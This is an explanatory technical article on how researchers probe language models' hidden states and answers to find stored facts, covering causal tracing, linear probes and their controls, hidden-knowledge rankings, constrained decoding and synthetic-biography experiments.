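# Probing language models for stored facts about entities the context does not mention

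## Stored facts, stated facts and how a probe reads them

A language model is a program that reads text, called the prompt, and computes how likely each possible next word is. Training sets billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, so that the model predicts a large body of text well, and many facts from that text can be recovered from the weights afterwards. A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts it learned in training and can produce without finding them in the prompt. The model can also use facts stated in the prompt, which are called contextual knowledge.

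An answer looks the same whether a model recalled it or copied it from the prompt. One way to investigate further is probing, in which an experimenter trains a small classifier on the numbers the model computes while it reads, then checks what the classifier can predict from them. The source of an answer matters in practice. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, point out that a prompt should usually override an outdated stored fact, but a false statement planted in a prompt should not override a true one.

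### One fact under three prompts

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Poland, capital, Warsaw). Take three prompts that all end with the words "The capital of Poland is":

- The ending stands alone, with no context.
- A paragraph about plant cells comes first. It is silent about Poland.
- The sentence "The capital of Poland is London" comes first.

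With no context, "Warsaw" can come only from the weights. The same is true with the plant-cell paragraph, which contains no capital to copy, although it may still interfere with recall. In the London prompt, the context and the weights give different capitals.

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, compared systems under these same conditions (no context, irrelevant context, conflicting context). They count a fact as known if the model answers the question correctly without context. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, use a looser definition, in which the parametric object is whatever the model G outputs for a query q(s, r) about subject s and relation r, o′ = G(q(s, r)), true or false. If a model without context names Kraków as the capital of Poland, it holds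 the parametric triple (Poland, capital, Kraków) by this definition, while Shaier and colleagues would class the capital of Poland as unknown knowledge. The looser definition suits experiments on where an answer came from, and the stricter one suits experiments on how much a model has learned.

The London prompt produces a context-memory conflict, in which the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues distinguish this from conflicts between passages of the context and conflicts between a model's answers to rewordings of the same question. Replacing the true object of a triple with a false one, here Warsaw with London, makes a substitution conflict. A model that answers "London" may never have stored "Warsaw", so Fouilhé and colleagues also asked every question without the false statement. On questions about who wrote a book, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia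 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the answers, so for those models the prompt with a false author tested only copying.

### Three senses of "not mentioned"

The phrase "the context does not mention it" covers three situations, and they call for different experiments.

A prompt may leave out the answer but still name the entity. For example, "The capital of Poland is" includes "Poland" but not "Warsaw", so the word "Poland" is an obvious place for an experimenter to look for what the model has stored about the country.

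A prompt may leave out the bridge entity, which connects the entity it names to the answer. For example, "The capital of the country that contains Kraków is" never names Poland, but the usual way to answer is to go from Kraków to Poland, then from Poland to Warsaw. The experimenter can still look at the words that describe Poland, "the country that contains Kraków".

The text may also not mention the subject at all. Suppose the model has read only the plant-cell paragraph, and the experimenter wants to know what facts it stores about Poland. No position in the text corresponds to Poland, so the experimenter has to add one by appending the name or a question, or by inserting a special marker token that stands for the entity. Any of these changes the input, so the probe then reads the model's response to the paragraph plus the addition.

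### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the name "Pietro Mennea" can become the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the computation at token position i and layer l is

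h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h is the hidden state, the vector for that position at that layer. The term a comes from attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The term m comes from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on one position at a time. Each layer adds to a running sum at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the final position.

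A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a hidden state cannot reflect words that come later. The hidden state at "Poland" can reflect that the question concerns a capital in "The capital of Poland is", but not in "Poland's capital is", where "capital" comes after it. Tighidet and colleagues used the mask to check their own method. Their classifier predicted whether an answer would follow the prompt or the weights. At the first token, which precedes the false object, it scored about 50%, the chance level on their balanced test set. A higher score would have pointed to a flaw in the data.

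The standard account of factual recall grew out of two studies. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
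3. In the restored run the noise stays, but the experimenter puts one saved hidden state back in its place and measures how far the probability recovers.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

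Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves through GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J by blocking attention from the final position to chosen earlier positions, across several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. From these and further tests, they described three steps. Early MLPs add many associated facts to the state at the subject's last token, information about the relation moves to the final position, and attention heads there extract the attribute that the relation specifies. For Poland, the state at the name would carry Warsaw along with much else about the country, and "capital" would determine what the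 later layers extract.

Later work keeps this outline but complicates the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests on several model families and found that in Qwen-based models early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's state at successive layers to find the earliest layer after which the model needs no further processing of the subject at its own position. On average, this was between layers 4 and 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and about layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Several layers, not always adjacent, did the necessary processing, and in about 80% of cases a second set of layers could also do it. Whether models normally use this second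 set is unclear. The final position can also do more than collect information from the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts that depend on a year given in the prompt. In four models, the year affected recall partly through the subject's last token and partly through a direct route to the final position.

The last token of a subject's name is still a good place to probe for facts about that subject, and it becomes one early in the network. But parametric knowledge is stored in the weights, while a probe reads hidden states, which the model computes afresh for each text. If nothing in the text leads the model to compute anything about Poland, there may be no hidden state from which a probe could recover Warsaw, even if the weights reliably store the fact.

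### Linear probes and what to compare them with

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one hidden state h and returns a probability for each possible label:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W holds one row of weights per label, b adds a constant to each label's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For two labels and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the probe has 4,098 trainable parameters. The experimenter trains only W and b, not the language model's weights, on labelled examples and tests the probe on held-out examples. The experimenter must also choose the probe placement, which is the token position and layer the probe reads from.

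A probe's accuracy means little by itself. For example, suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a probe can tell from the hidden state at a country's name if the model can name its capital. The experimenter uses 1,000 sentences such as "Her flight to Poland left at noon", ten for each of 100 countries. When asked with no context, the model gives the right capital for 70 of the countries. A probe trained on 800 of the sentences labels the other 200 with 90% accuracy.

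| Invented example | Same countries in training and test | Test countries new to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "can name it" | 70% | 70% |
| Probe on hidden states | 90% | 82% |
| Same probe, shuffled labels | 86% | 64% |
| Classifier that sees only the text | 89% | 79% |

Always guessing the majority label would already score 70 of the probe's 90 points. Next the experimenter gives each country a random label, in the same 70 to 30 proportion, and keeps that label in both training and test. The retrained probe scores 86%. The random labels have nothing to do with capitals, so the probe must have recognised each country and memorised its label, and it could have done the same with the real labels. To rule this out, the experimenter tests the probe with real labels on 20 countries absent from training, and its accuracy drops to 82%.

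The text-only classifier is harder to beat. It uses only the words, not the hidden states, yet it reaches 79% on new countries, perhaps because names containing "Saint" or "Islands" tend to belong to small states whose capitals the model gets wrong. The probe scores only three points higher. That difference is six of the 200 test sentences, fewer than the ten for a single country, so the experimenter has no good evidence that the probe detects anything beyond what can be inferred from the name.

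Real probes have the same problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label test and defined selectivity as the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on random labels. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its near-perfect accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. The right way to shuffle labels depends on which shortcut the experimenter wants to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels among states at the same position, because a probe might infer only how far along the text a hidden state lay.

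According to Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the comparison that studies most often omit is the text-only one. Kazei trained probes on the hidden state just before a model begins its answer and compared them with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the hidden state added 2.4 points on a set of 784 questions, less than the variation between test splits. For predicting whether an answer would be a refusal or a wrong guess, it added 7.4 points. On two other question sets, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best text-only classifier by 21 to 25 points. Without this comparison, it would be hard to tell which probes predict much better than the question text alone.

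A low score shows only that this probe could not find the property at this position and layer. A more flexible probe, a later layer or a prompt that brings up the subject might still reveal it.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. A model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model normally applies it only to the last layer's hidden state. The experimenter applies it to an intermediate layer's hidden state and sees which tokens score highest. In the London prompt, the experimenter can do this at the final position in each layer and compare the scores of "Warsaw" and "London".

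Applying the output layer to earlier hidden states is a rough method, since that layer suits the last hidden state and earlier layers may encode the same content differently. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the method gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while a version with a trained adjustment for each layer did. The method can also miss a fact that is present but not prominent. Geva and colleagues applied the output layer to subject states from which attention later extracted the right answer. The answer's average rank was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an experimenter who looked only at the top ten tokens would usually have concluded that the fact was not there.

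### Readable information and used information

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is present. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) names this as a main limitation. Because the probe is trained separately from the model, its success cannot show that the model relies on the information the probe found. For example, a probe might read Poland's continent almost perfectly from the hidden state at "Poland" even if the model does not use that information to produce "Warsaw". Belinkov cites experiments in which Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties from hidden states. Erasing some properties that probes had read with high accuracy did little harm to the model's predictions.

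Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires a causal intervention, which means changing something inside the model and observing the output. Causal tracing and blocked attention are examples. Another is copying the hidden state at "Hungary" from one run into the position of "Poland" in another. If the model then answers "Budapest", the copied state carried information the answer depends on.

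Interventions also have weaknesses. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention at some layers does not remove information already transferred at earlier layers. Choe and colleagues found that in Qwen models, restoring early attention had a large effect, but cutting it by a standard method had little. The two results agreed only when they used a stronger block. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the best places to edit a fact often differ from those that causal tracing identifies as important.

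Still, an intervention can correct the obvious interpretation of a probe. The probe that distinguished refusals from wrong guesses in Qwen3-1.7B found a direction that controls how a reply begins, though it might seem to have found a record of which facts the model lacks. When Kazei pushed the hidden state along this direction, most wrong answers became replies that opened like refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the correct answers unchanged, so the facts behind those answers do not depend on the direction.

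## Measuring stored facts with no context: answers compared with hidden states

The simplest way to measure a model's parametric knowledge is to ask questions with no context and grade the answers. But a wrong answer is hard to interpret, because the model may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to produce it for that question. Better questions can bring out some of these stored facts, and a probe on hidden states may detect others.

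### Fill-in-the-blank questions

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early test called LAMA. It turns triples into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and a model counts as knowing the fact if it predicts the missing word. The researchers wrote one template for each relation and changed only the subject. The largest set of facts came from Wikidata, an online database of triples, and covered 41 relations. Every answer had to be a single token, which ruled out "New York", for example. The best model overall was BERT-large, a transformer that has no causal mask and so can use the words on both sides of a blank.

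Petroni and colleagues found that some templates worked better than others for the same relation. They treated a model's score as a lower bound on its knowledge because another wording might have produced the right answer.

Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, showed how much a prompt's wording could affect the answer. For "Rodmarton is a ___", BERT-large's top prediction was "farmer", although Rodmarton is an English village. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that a particular airport is an airport, the top two predictions became "town" and "village". When it began with "Nantmor is a village", the probability of "village" rose to 76%. On the Wikidata facts, adding ten such examples with similar subjects raised BERT-large's accuracy from 32.5% to 44.8%, with no change to its weights.

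Some of that increase may not come from stored knowledge. The Nantmor sentence contains the answer, so BERT-large could have copied it. The airport sentence is better evidence, because it shows only what sort of word belongs in the blank. In other cases the original template was misleading. One ended "is affiliated with the ___ religion", which calls for "Christian", but the answer key had "Christianity".

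Fill-in-the-blank scores can also be too high. Adding examples made BERT-large less accurate on questions about where and when people were born or died. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that the model had been guessing birthplaces from names, such as an Italian city for an Italian-sounding name. If so, a LAMA score includes lucky guesses and is not a true lower bound either.

Template sentences also differ from the text that models learn from. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested 16 models on ten datasets, four made from templates and six from naturally occurring sentences. Two collections of facts came in both forms. The largest difference was for BERT-large on the Wikidata facts, where top-answer accuracy was 72% with natural sentences and 30% with templates. The models' ranking also changed, and on the same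 facts RoBERTa-large placed 7th with natural sentences and 12th with templates.

The higher scores may not be more accurate, because the natural sentences came from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, and they often include clues that a template leaves out. For example, one sentence with a missing birth year gives the person's birthday, birthplace and profession. All these models are small by current standards, but the basic problem applies to any test that grades one answer to one wording.

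### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how well a model's computations separate correct answers from plausible wrong ones, rather than relying on a single answer.

For a question q, let A be the set of correct answers, including different names for the same thing, and let W be a set of wrong answers of the same type, such as other companies. A scoring function S uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge according to S is

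K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (number of all pairs)

where each pair combines a correct answer a from A with a wrong answer w from W. K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and random scores would give about 0.5. A tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over all rewordings of the question. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if the scoring function gets every pair right and 0 otherwise.

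An external scoring function can use only the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tested three:

- The generation probability, P(a | q), is the probability that the model produces answer a to question q. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- The length-adjusted probability is the geometric mean of the same token probabilities, so that long answers do not score low just for being long.
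- P(True) comes from a different prompt, which shows the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of the reply "correct".

An internal scoring function can also use hidden states. Here the function was a linear probe on a hidden state computed from the question and a proposed answer together. The score was the probe's estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct.

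The paper gives an example from Gemma 2 9B for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
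| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" but ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so it orders three pairs correctly. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

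All six of the probe's scores are below 0.5, so a yes-or-no classifier with the usual threshold would reject every answer, including the correct ones. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores. The example is weak evidence that Gemma had stored the name of the bus's maker, because a rule that ranked answers higher for sharing a word with the question would also get all eight pairs right.

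A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts, in this sense, if its average K is higher with an internal scoring function than with any external one, by more than chance would explain. "Hidden" does not imply deliberate concealment, as in models trained to withhold a fact. The definition covers every possible external function, but the experiment could compare only a few.

The probe also tests recognition, which is easier than recall, because the input already contains the correct answer when the model computes the hidden state. (Some other probes read a state computed from the entity's name alone.) P(True) tests recognition too, so it is a closer comparison for the probe than generation probability is.

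### Answers that models recognise but rarely generate

Gekhman and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 test questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They chose relations with one clear answer that is hard to guess. They left out capital cities because there are only about 200 to choose from.

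For each question, the researchers collected candidate answers in three steps:

1. They took the model's greedy answer, which it builds by choosing the most probable token at every step.
2. They drew 1,000 more answers at random according to the model's probabilities. Wrong answers that a model generates itself are harder to reject than names picked at random.
3. They added the correct answer from the dataset if the model had not produced it, which was necessary for 64% of questions.

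A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared each candidate with the correct answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgements by hand and estimated that it was more than 99% accurate.

The probe had a higher average K than each of the three external functions in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its advantage over the best of them averaged 40% in relative terms, so if the best external function had a K of 0.5, a 40% advantage would give the probe 0.7. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external function, and it did especially well for Llama, which could still verify much of what it failed to generate.

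In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where no correct answer had appeared in any form and the dataset's answer had a generation probability below 1%.

The probe's practical value is limited because it can select a correct answer only if the model has sampled one. The models' greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that requires already knowing the answer.

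*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion without using hidden states. In tests of 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, the main obstacle to correct answers was recalling facts, not storing them. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Reasoning also adds text to the context, so a model may sometimes work out an answer from related facts instead of remembering it.

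*Inside-Out* defines knowledge as an average over rewordings of a question, but its experiment used only one wording per question because sampling and grading so many answers took a lot of compute. The reported K values therefore measure how well each scoring function ranked answers to that one wording.

### Could the probe have learned the facts itself?

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, 500 for each relation, whereas the external functions had no training. This gave the probe an advantage, and it might have learned facts from its training data instead of reading them from the model.

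Several precautions make this unlikely:

- The training and test questions did not overlap. For marriages, the researchers also removed reversed versions of the same fact. Otherwise the probe could have learned from "Who is Anna married to?" that Ben was correct, then used this when the test asked about Ben's spouse.
- The probe was linear, and training it on 1,000 questions worked almost as well as training it on 2,000. If it had depended on memorising facts, more facts should have helped more.
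- The training questions were ones that the model had answered correctly. Each supplied one correct and one wrong answer, so the probe had to tell answers to the same question apart. It could not succeed just by detecting which questions the model found easy.

A probe trained without any information about the Volvo B58 could not have stored the name of its manufacturer, but it could still have learned general patterns that favour correct answers. The filters allowed the same record label or manufacturer to be the correct answer in both training and test questions, so the probe could have learned that some companies are correct more often than others.

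The classifier could also have learned differences in style. The correct training answers came from greedy decoding, while the wrong ones came from sampling with extra randomness, which tends to produce odder text. At test time, many correct answers came from the dataset, while the wrong ones came from the model. A classifier that preferred tidy, conventional names might benefit from these differences even without access to hidden states.

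Two further comparisons would help to settle the question, one with a text-only classifier trained on the same 2,000 questions and answers, and one with a classifier trained to combine the three external scores. If the probe beat both, its advantage would be much harder to attribute to training. None of the three external functions in the experiment provides this test.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces much of the reported accuracy of such probes to superficial patterns in the questions. Ranking answers to the same question rules out this shortcut, because a pattern in the question alone affects every candidate answer equally and so cannot raise K. Patterns in the answers could still raise it.

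Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how much of the apparent gap between probes and answers requires access to hidden states. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scored higher than a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time. AUC resembles K but compares answers across different questions.

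The model's output scores also contained most of this information. Ranking the conclusions by the difference between their "YES" and "NO" scores gave an AUC of 0.89 without any training. The small model was strongly biased towards "YES", and adjusting a single threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8B model, hidden states added almost nothing, since the probe's AUC was 0.989 and that of the output scores was 0.980.

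This result does not explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because P(True) already ranks answers by output probabilities, and a general bias towards calling answers correct would not change their order. The small gap for Llama, but not the 57% gap for Gemma, fits the finding that output scores contain most of the information a probe can extract.

A second experiment by Villuri and colleagues raises a more serious problem for *Inside-Out*. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier that used only ten surface features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than probes did. For the 4B model, the classifier's AUC was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818. These models often failed by writing sentence fragments, which are easy to spot. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, so their length and format probably reveal less, but measuring how much less would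 require a text-only comparison.

Even a probe that passed this test might detect good guesses as well as stored facts. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of outputs and of hidden states rarely check what the model saw in training. For example, the correct name for a person's spouse might rank first because it suits the person's country and period, even if the model never learned about the marriage.

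The evidence suggests that these models can often recognise correct answers that they almost never generate, and that the probe almost certainly did not memorise those answers. It is less certain how much of the probe's advantage over P(True) comes from knowledge that can be read only from the hidden states.

### Restricting answers to valid entities

Models sometimes seem to lack a fact only because of how researchers grade answers. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of who owns the Paris Métro station Villiers. If the answer key has "RATP Group" and the model gives the company's full French name, exact matching marks the answer wrong. Looser matching can make grading worse. With one version of the answer key, the wrong answer "Paris" resembled the correct string more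 closely than a valid short name did.

Their method limits what the model can write:

1. For each question, a program looks up every object of the relation in a database, such as every owner it lists for anything. Each entity has one standard name.
2. The program arranges the names in a tree in which each branch is a possible next token.
3. As the model answers, it can choose only tokens that continue a name in the tree. It can also choose a separator and begin another name.

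The model's weights and the question stay the same. The standard names remove disagreements over spelling, the tree prevents added explanations, and the separator allows partial credit. For example, suppose the answer key lists four teams for Lionel Messi, and a model names three of them plus one wrong team. Its precision (the share of its answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that it gave) are both 3/4, so its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.75, while all-or-nothing grading would give zero.

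El Hamdani and colleagues tested models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 19,137 questions. The restriction raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 70B from 32.3% to 46.0%, and from 8.7% to 32.0% on a second set of more specialised questions. With the restriction, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.0% on the first set, slightly more than the 70B model scored without it. The 70B model was still 13 points ahead when both used the restriction, so this result does not mean that the smaller model knows as much.

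*Inside-Out* supports the complaint about exact matching. When Gekhman and colleagues checked their grading, they estimated that exact matching would have accepted only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation.

However, the restriction also makes guessing easier, because the list contains the correct entity and rules out many wrong ones. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model answered "marble" without the restriction and "Tuckahoe marble" with it, which matched the answer key. The first answer was true but less specific, and the list may have supplied the missing detail. The gain in F1 therefore reflects both fairer grading and an easier task.

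The method uses only output probabilities, so any fact it recovers was already available externally and is not hidden knowledge in the *Inside-Out* sense. *Inside-Out* used a judge that accepted different names for the same entity, so exact matching cannot explain the gap it reports.

### An open question with an identifying clause

Both methods test for one particular fact. A model might not have stored a researcher's birthplace but still be able to describe her work in detail. If the test covers only her birthplace, the model will appear to have stored nothing about her.

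Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, avoid this problem with a measure called NameRank. They ask a model to describe what it knows about an entity, and they include a short clause in the prompt, such as "a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs", to distinguish people who share a name. They also tell the model to reply "unknown" if it does not recognise the entity.

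Another model then judges whether the reply contains at least one specific fact that is true of that entity, hard to guess and absent from the clause. An entity's NameRank is the share of 36 models whose replies pass, so a score of 0.12 means about four models passed. The study covered 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities.

Because the identifying clause is itself context, a model could earn credit by repeating or elaborating on it. Li and Shi tested for this with invented entities. Invented people and tools with equally detailed clauses scored 0.02 or less. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title makes it easier to guess what a paper contains. For 11 creators, they also added the name of the person's best-known work to the clause. The creators' average recognition fell by only 0.01, because the judge gave no credit for repeating the name.

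The open question was also less sensitive to wording than LAMA's templates. Across four versions of the prompt, the overall recognition rate stayed between 50% and 53%, and the verdicts for any two versions matched about 90% of the time. The choice of judge had a larger effect, since on a shared sample two judges marked 57% and 58% of replies as showing recognition, while a stricter one marked 42%. All three ranked the groups of entities in the same order, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the absolute scores.

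Asking models how well they know an entity was not a good substitute for testing them. Three models had to choose which of two entities they knew more about. Among entities that a model demonstrably knew, its choices were almost uncorrelated with its own scores in the main test. They instead followed how widely known each entity was across all 36 models.

NameRank trades detail for breadth. A model passes by giving one suitable fact, so the score does not show which other facts the model has stored. The score also depends on which name the question uses. The software library Tianshou scored 0.78, but its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. NameRank also counts a person as unknown to a model that replies "unknown", even if the model could have recognised that person's work from a list.

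## Synthetic biographies: where in a text a stored fact becomes readable

When a model is trained on internet text, an experimenter rarely knows what that text included about a person, or whether it contained the test question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies. They knew which facts each model had memorised, so they could test where in a text a probe could recover those facts.

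### The people and their biographies

Each invented person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program drew the first five at random, independently of one another and of the name, from lists such as one of 300 universities and one of 263 employers. The work city is where the employer has its headquarters. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park.

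A biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and the program had about 50 templates for each. In the basic version, every person has one biography, the attributes come in the order above, and the name appears only at the start. Allen-Zhu and Li varied this text in several ways:

- **Rewording:** each person has two or five biographies, with the same facts in the same order but newly chosen templates.
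- **Shuffling:** the same six sentences appear in one, two or five random orders.
- **Repeated names:** the full name replaces the pronoun in every sentence.

They also combined these changes. The main model was a slightly modified GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it until it predicted the attributes in its biographies with more than 99% accuracy, so it had memorised the text.

Because the attributes are random, a name such as "Anya Briar Forger" contains no information about the person's employer, so a classifier given only the name could do no better than always predicting the most common employer.

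### Position probing

Position probing tests how early in a biography each attribute becomes readable. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter freezes the trained model, so that its layers no longer change.
2. The model reads a biography, and the experimenter takes the last layer's hidden state at six positions, each just before an attribute first appears. In "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms", the position is "at".
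3. The experimenter adds a small trainable change to the embedding table, which holds the vector that the model first assigns to each token.
4. A linear classifier learns to predict an attribute from the hidden state at one of these positions. Six attributes and six positions make 36 tasks.
5. The probe trains on half of the people, and the test uses the others.

The change in step 3 has rank 2. If E is the embedding table, with 50,256 rows of 768 numbers, the new table is

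E′ = E + AB

where A has 50,256 rows and 2 columns, and B has 2 rows and 768 columns. Every token's vector can move, but only along two directions that all tokens share. This adds about 102,000 trainable numbers, compared with 38.6 million in the table itself. It helps the frozen model with an unfamiliar task, since a model that has just read "was born on" would normally prepare to predict a date, not an employer. Because of this change, Allen-Zhu and Li describe their probes as nearly linear. Experiments with entity markers allow a larger trainable change.

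In the model trained on single biographies, the probe predicted the employer with 1% to 2.4% accuracy at the positions just before the birth city, the university and the major. Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5%. At the token just before the employer, the probe's accuracy was 99.5%.

The jump only confirms that the model had memorised the biography, because the model predicts the employer from the state just before it. The low scores before the jump are more informative, because the model had already read the full name and the probe still found almost no trace of the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the model recalls the employer from the whole preceding text, for example by linking a particular birthday and university together to Meta, and does not attach the employer to the name.

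When each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, all six attributes were readable with nearly 100% accuracy from the first position, before the text had stated any of them.

The same probe gave both results, so it could not have supplied the facts itself. The single-biography model's low scores were not due to a weak probe either, since a rank-4 change to the embeddings made little difference and small trainable changes inside the layers did not significantly improve the scores. The probes read only the last layer, so they could have missed a fact that an earlier layer held briefly, but the models' answers to questions agree with the probe results.

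### Readable facts and answerable questions

To test whether the models could use what they had memorised, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions about half of the people. They then asked the models the same six questions about the other half and accepted only exact answers.

| Biographies in training | Employer readable at first position | Birth city readable at first position | Questions answered correctly |
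|---|---|---|---|
| One, in fixed order | about 2% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| One, in random order | 21.4% | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Five rewordings, in fixed order | 5.5% | 44.6% | 41% |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 97.0% | 58.0% | 70% |
| Five rewordings, in random order | 99.9% | 100% | 96.6% |

The probe columns give accuracy on the attribute's first token, and the last column is an average over all six attributes. The 21.4% in the second row is inflated because, when the order is random, the employer comes first in about one biography in six, and in those biographies the first position is also the one just before the employer.

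The 9.7% in the first row is an average of uneven results. The model correctly answered 33% of questions about birth dates, which always came straight after the name in training, but only about 5% of questions about the other five attributes. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed. Full fine-tuning produced nearly perfect answers about the people in the fine-tuning set, so the models could learn the question format. Fine-tuning probably didn't make the models forget the biographies, because they also failed with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small additions to them.

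Rewording and shuffling helped in different ways. Five rewordings in a fixed order left the employer almost unreadable at the first position, presumably because the birth date, university and major still came before it every time and the model could rely on them. Once the order varied, only the name always came before the employer. With one biography in fixed order, repeating the name also raised the employer's readability at the three earlier positions from about 2% to between 53% and 56%.

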